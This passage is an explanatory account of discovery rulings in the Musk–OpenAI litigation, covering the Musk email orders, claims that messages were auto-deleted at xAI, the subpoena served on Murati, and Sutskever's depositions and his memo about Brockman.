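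On May 13, 2026, Hal Ray, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, ordered X and xAI to produce relevant emails from both accounts by June 3. He cited Hixson's July order to show that Musk controls the accounts. That order supports only part of Ray's conclusion, because Hixson had decided what Musk himself must produce as a party, and Musk's control of a SpaceX mailbox doesn't automatically give xAI a right to it. To conclude that the companies had to produce the emails, Ray relied on an earlier Texas case, which held that a company controls an executive's other accounts when the executive uses them for its business.

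X and xAI objected. OpenAI responded that they had produced only 10 emails written by Musk and two of his text exchanges, more than two months after the deadline for most of their documents. It also said that another court had already found the Tesla and SpaceX emails relevant, according to MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026). However, Ray had cited Hixson only on the issue of control and had decided relevance himself.

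District Judge Mark Pittman upheld Ray on June 2, and his reasoning fits the Texas facts better. xAI's chief financial officer had sent company updates to Musk's SpaceX address. 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails* reported that Pittman said this alone was enough, because X and xAI have a right to documents when their chief executive does their business from an outside account. That reasoning requires someone to show that company business went through the account, whereas Hixson's finding, as Ray described it, rested on Musk's control of the mailbox, whatever he used it for.

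### Claims that Musk's side deleted messages

In its February 2, 2026 brief in Texas, OpenAI quoted Hixson's September order criticizing the text productions as background to a much more serious accusation that xAI was systematically and intentionally destroying evidence.

The main support was a sworn statement from a former xAI chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said senior leaders discussed business almost entirely on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. According to him, Musk set their exchanges to disappear within a week, with shorter limits for more sensitive information, and preferred short settings to make sure messages weren't preserved. He didn't recall anyone telling him to preserve documents for the lawsuit against OpenAI, which was already under way. His statement is firsthand evidence of how people at xAI communicated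 but weaker evidence of Musk's motives, and he now works for OpenAI.

xAI's side had denied OpenAI's request to admit that its executives used disappearing messages for relevant business, saying it wasn't currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI called this evasive, since nobody can find a message that has already deleted itself. It asked the court to order Musk's companies to stop using such tools for business and to appoint a neutral forensic inspector.

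In the passage OpenAI quoted, Hixson didn't say that Musk deleted anything. "Something has likely gone significantly wrong" could refer to lost messages, a phone that nobody collected, or a badly run search. He ordered another search, which would make little sense if he thought the messages no longer existed. The Delaware court went further in October 2022, in the case over the Twitter purchase. It concluded that people on Musk's side had likely let Signal automatically delete relevant messages, which were then "irretrievably lost." That finding doesn't show that any texts with Zilis about OpenAI disappeared.

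There is no public report that the Texas court has ruled on the destruction claim. At the May 2026 hearing, X and xAI said they were still producing texts and messages from XChat, X's messaging service, and Ray gave them until June 3 to finish. *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026) reports that X and xAI resolved their claims against Apple in September 2026, but that the case against OpenAI continued.

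## What former OpenAI leaders had to give: Murati, Sutskever and the Brockman memo

Musk also wanted evidence from two former OpenAI leaders. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive when the board fired Altman. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, sat on that board and voted for the firing. Hixson issued orders concerning both of them in October 2025. The known details come from press reports, a few of which quote the orders.

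### What an outside witness owes

Neither Murati nor Sutskever was a party to the lawsuit, so Musk needed subpoenas. A deposition subpoena requires the witness to appear, normally for one day of up to seven hours. A witness can withhold documents by objecting in writing, but to avoid the deposition they have to ask a court to cancel or limit the subpoena.

At the deposition, the witness's lawyer can object to a question, but the witness generally has to answer it anyway. The main exception is for privileged information, such as conversations with a lawyer. The lawyer isn't supposed to tell the witness not to answer just because a question seems irrelevant. The other side needs the witness's agreement or the court's permission for a second day of questioning.

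A court can hold a witness in contempt for ignoring a subpoena, which can mean fines or jail, but only if someone served the subpoena properly. Musk could summon Altman by sending a notice to Altman's lawyers, who were already in the case. An outsider may have no lawyer and may not know that anyone wants her testimony. That's why Federal Rule 45 requires "delivering a copy to the named person," and why courts generally want it delivered by hand.

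Judges do make exceptions. In *Colombo v. Palo Alto Unified* (2025), another case in the same federal district, the judge noted that many courts allow a different method of delivery if it is likely to give the witness fair notice and time to object. He allowed one because the witness already knew about the subpoena and the lawyers had tried hard to deliver it.

### Eleven attempts to reach Murati

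Musk's process servers and investigators tried 11 times to hand Murati a subpoena and said that she and her security had "stonewalled" them. A magistrate judge then let Musk send it by Federal Express, Eslinger (2025) reported on October 10 in *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'*. The judge was almost certainly Hixson, since he was handling the discovery disputes.

Delivering a package is weaker proof of notice than handing papers over in person, because a receptionist might sign for the package and forget it. But if Musk's account was right, Murati's guards had been turning people away for some time, and she probably had a good idea what those people were carrying. Discovery was also about to end, so if Musk had been forced to keep trying in person, Murati could have avoided testifying by staying behind her security for a few more weeks.

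Murati gave a deposition before the end of 2025, and jurors watched a recording of it on May 6, 2026. Musk still hadn't managed to serve her in early October, so the ruling very likely helped him get that testimony, though she may have agreed to cooperate once she had lost. The ruling is more closely linked to something the jury heard than most of Hixson's discovery rulings are.

Murati said Altman was "creating chaos" and complained of him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person," according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. She also testified that he had lied to her about whether a new AI model needed a safety board's review, Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*.

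Murati also featured in the trial's most popular exhibit. While Altman was out of the job, he texted her asking whether things were moving "directionally good or bad." She answered, "Sam this is very bad." Fortune (2026) reports that her reply inspired many memes.

### Sutskever's first deposition

Sutskever sat for a deposition in San Francisco on October 1, 2025, and the court later unsealed parts of it. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, asked him about a 52-page memo criticizing Altman. Sutskever had written it for the board's three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and sent it as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks.

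According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Molo then asked about another document, and Sutskever confirmed that he had drafted a similar memo critical of Greg Brockman and sent it to the board too. This testimony establishes that Sutskever wrote the Brockman memo. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) describes it as a memo *by* Brockman, but MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025), published two weeks later, correctly describes it as *about* him.

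Molo asked whether any version of the memo still existed. Sutskever said that various lawyers had copies, including his own. His lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, told him not to say who else might have one if he knew that only from his lawyers. Molo objected that giving a document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. He was right, since otherwise anyone could keep a document out of discovery by sending it to their attorney. But Agnolucci's instruction covered only what Sutskever's lawyers had told him.

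They also fought about money. Molo wanted to know what Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth when the board fired Altman, and again when Sutskever left the company in 2024. Agnolucci let him say that he still had a stake and that its value had gone up since he left, but she told him not to put a number on it. The argument got so heated that the court reporter stopped taking it down and called a five-minute break. (Sutskever did answer a related question. He thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, because he didn't know who else it would be.)

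At the end of the day's questioning, Molo said the deposition had to stay open because of the memo and the unanswered questions about the stake. Agnolucci refused to bring her client back.

### Had Musk asked too late?

Agnolucci objected to producing the memo, arguing that Musk's lawyers had known about it and never asked for it. She pointed out that press coverage and one of Molo's exhibits mentioned it. The two sides had also negotiated at length over what Sutskever would produce, and she said the requests didn't cover the memo. Molo replied that he had learned of it only that day.

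On October 17, Hixson ordered Sutskever to produce the memo. He thought it didn't matter whether Musk should have asked sooner. The public knew only that the memo was "self-deleting," so Musk's side had no reason to think it could get the memo until Sutskever testified that copies existed. Hixson also found the memo relevant, MLex reported.

His answer distinguishes between knowing that Sutskever once wrote a memo and knowing that anybody still had it. That's sensible, but Agnolucci had a better case than it suggests. Lawyers often ask for documents that may no longer exist, since doing so adds only a line to a request. Musk's lawyers also brought the Altman memo to the deposition, and Sutskever had sent that one in the same disappearing form. Its survival strongly suggested that the other memo might have survived too, although Musk's lawyers may not have had the Altman memo for long.

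The order still seems proportionate, since Sutskever's lawyers already had the memo and he didn't need to search for anything.

The memo was also clearly connected to the case, because Brockman is a defendant and the board removed him as its chairman on the day it fired Altman.

### The value of Sutskever's stake

Hixson's October 17 order also required Sutskever to sit for a second deposition, about his stake in OpenAI. Musk's lawyers had argued that the stake might influence his testimony and that they deserved to know its size. Hixson rejected the objection that these were private financial details, according to *Court in Musk suit orders Sutskever to disclose OpenAI stake* (Hemmadi, 2025).

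Sutskever had some reason to complain, because nobody was suing him and he had already admitted to having a stake that had grown. But the size of the stake mattered, since a juror might ignore a few thousand dollars in shares and think very differently about a few billion. His lawyers had also weakened his privacy argument by marking the whole deposition for attorneys' eyes only, so a number given that day would have gone only to the lawyers in the case.

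### The contempt request and the appeal to Gonzalez Rogers

Sutskever offered to let Musk's lawyers review the memo under strict confidentiality and to sit for a narrowly limited video deposition. Musk asked Hixson to start contempt proceedings. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit* reports that Sutskever called that request "hastily filed" and "manufactured," and said the October 17 order violated his constitutional right to financial privacy and disregarded earlier agreements on the subpoena's scope.

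On October 29 Hixson refused Musk's request because his order hadn't set a firm deadline. He then gave Sutskever until November 5 to hand over the memo and finish the deposition, unless Gonzalez Rogers put the order on hold. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Co-Founder Dodges Musk Contempt Bid, For Now*, treated the result as a reprieve for Sutskever, but it lasted only a week and gave him none of the conditions he wanted.

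Gonzalez Rogers ruled on October 31. MLex reported that she agreed with Hixson's analysis and found that he "did not act contrary to law" in ordering Sutskever to produce the memo, which she said the board had reviewed before firing Altman. MLex quotes only passages about the memo. But she also told Sutskever to "exercise more restraint," and Koenig reported that she objected to his filing motions while the federal courts were working unpaid. Sutskever is therefore unlikely to have had more success with the second deposition.

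There is no public report that the second deposition took place. However, Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever said at trial that his stake was worth about $5 billion as of November 2025 and about $7 billion by the time he testified. The earlier date matches Hixson's deadline, so Sutskever probably gave the $5 billion figure in the deposition Hixson ordered.

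Musk's lawyers asked to treat Sutskever as a hostile witness because of his stake, which would have let them ask him leading questions. Gonzalez Rogers refused, but gave lawyers for both Musk and OpenAI extra leeway because of Sutskever's "unique position," according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

### Why the board fired Altman, according to Sutskever

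Sutskever testified for about an hour on May 11, 2026. He said Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined executives, and pitted them against one another. He thought an environment where executives lacked correct information couldn't serve any grand goal, including building safe AI.

Most of this was already in the October 1 deposition, so Musk didn't need the October 17 order to get it. The line about lying comes from the first page of the Altman memo, and Sutskever had confirmed under oath that it was his view. He had also said that he wanted the board to fire Altman, that he had been considering it for at least a year, and that the board rushed the process because it was inexperienced. Even the brief talks about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which made news at trial, were in the earlier transcript.

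Reuters reported that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman. In his deposition, however, Sutskever said "planning" was the wrong word, because removing Altman wasn't feasible until several directors had left and most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with him. He collected the screenshots after one or more of the independent directors asked for them.

The deposition also shows how much Sutskever relied on Murati. Most or all of the screenshots came from her, as did his claims that Altman had been pushed out of the startup incubator Y Combinator and that Brockman had been "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe. Sutskever checked neither claim with the people who would have known. In the memo, he also accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon thought of a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo, but he never asked Kwon. He told OpenAI's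 lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge."

This makes Murati's testimony more valuable than his on several of the accusations. Her account of Altman misleading her about a safety review seems to concern the same episode, and she was there. Toner and McCauley also testified to concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), but much of their evidence had come from Sutskever's memo.

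OpenAI's lawyers also got a lot out of Sutskever's first deposition. When Agnolucci asked why the board's process was relevant, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy answered that the magistrate judge had ruled such matters relevant, referring to the July order on Altman's firing, which Musk had won. Agnolucci thought the order covered the firing but not questions such as where the directors lived. Eddy continued, and Sutskever described a hurried board acting on secondhand information.

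Sutskever also helped OpenAI at trial. WIRED reported that he said the company needed far more money than donations could supply and that becoming a for-profit was the consensus way forward. He stood to lose money on his stake if Musk won, so jurors had a reason to be careful with testimony that helped OpenAI. But his criticism of Altman went against his financial interest, which makes it somewhat more believable.

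There is no public report of the Brockman memo's contents, or of either side showing it to the jury. Musk's lawyers presumably received it by November 5, but under the protective order they could have read it without anyone else seeing it.

### Brockman's journal and the copyright suits

The Brockman document that did become public was his journal. In a 2017 entry he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Molo questioned him about it at trial after Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reported that Gonzalez Rogers had already cited the journal when she let the case go forward. The journal surfaced during discovery, but no public report ties it to an order by Hixson.

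In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Wang, in another court, ordered OpenAI to give the Brockman memo to the copyright holders suing it. In May, after OpenAI had beaten Musk at trial, she also gave them the deposition transcripts of Altman, Brockman, Nadella and the person OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs' motion to get depositions*. The four transcripts did not include Murati's or Sutskever's.
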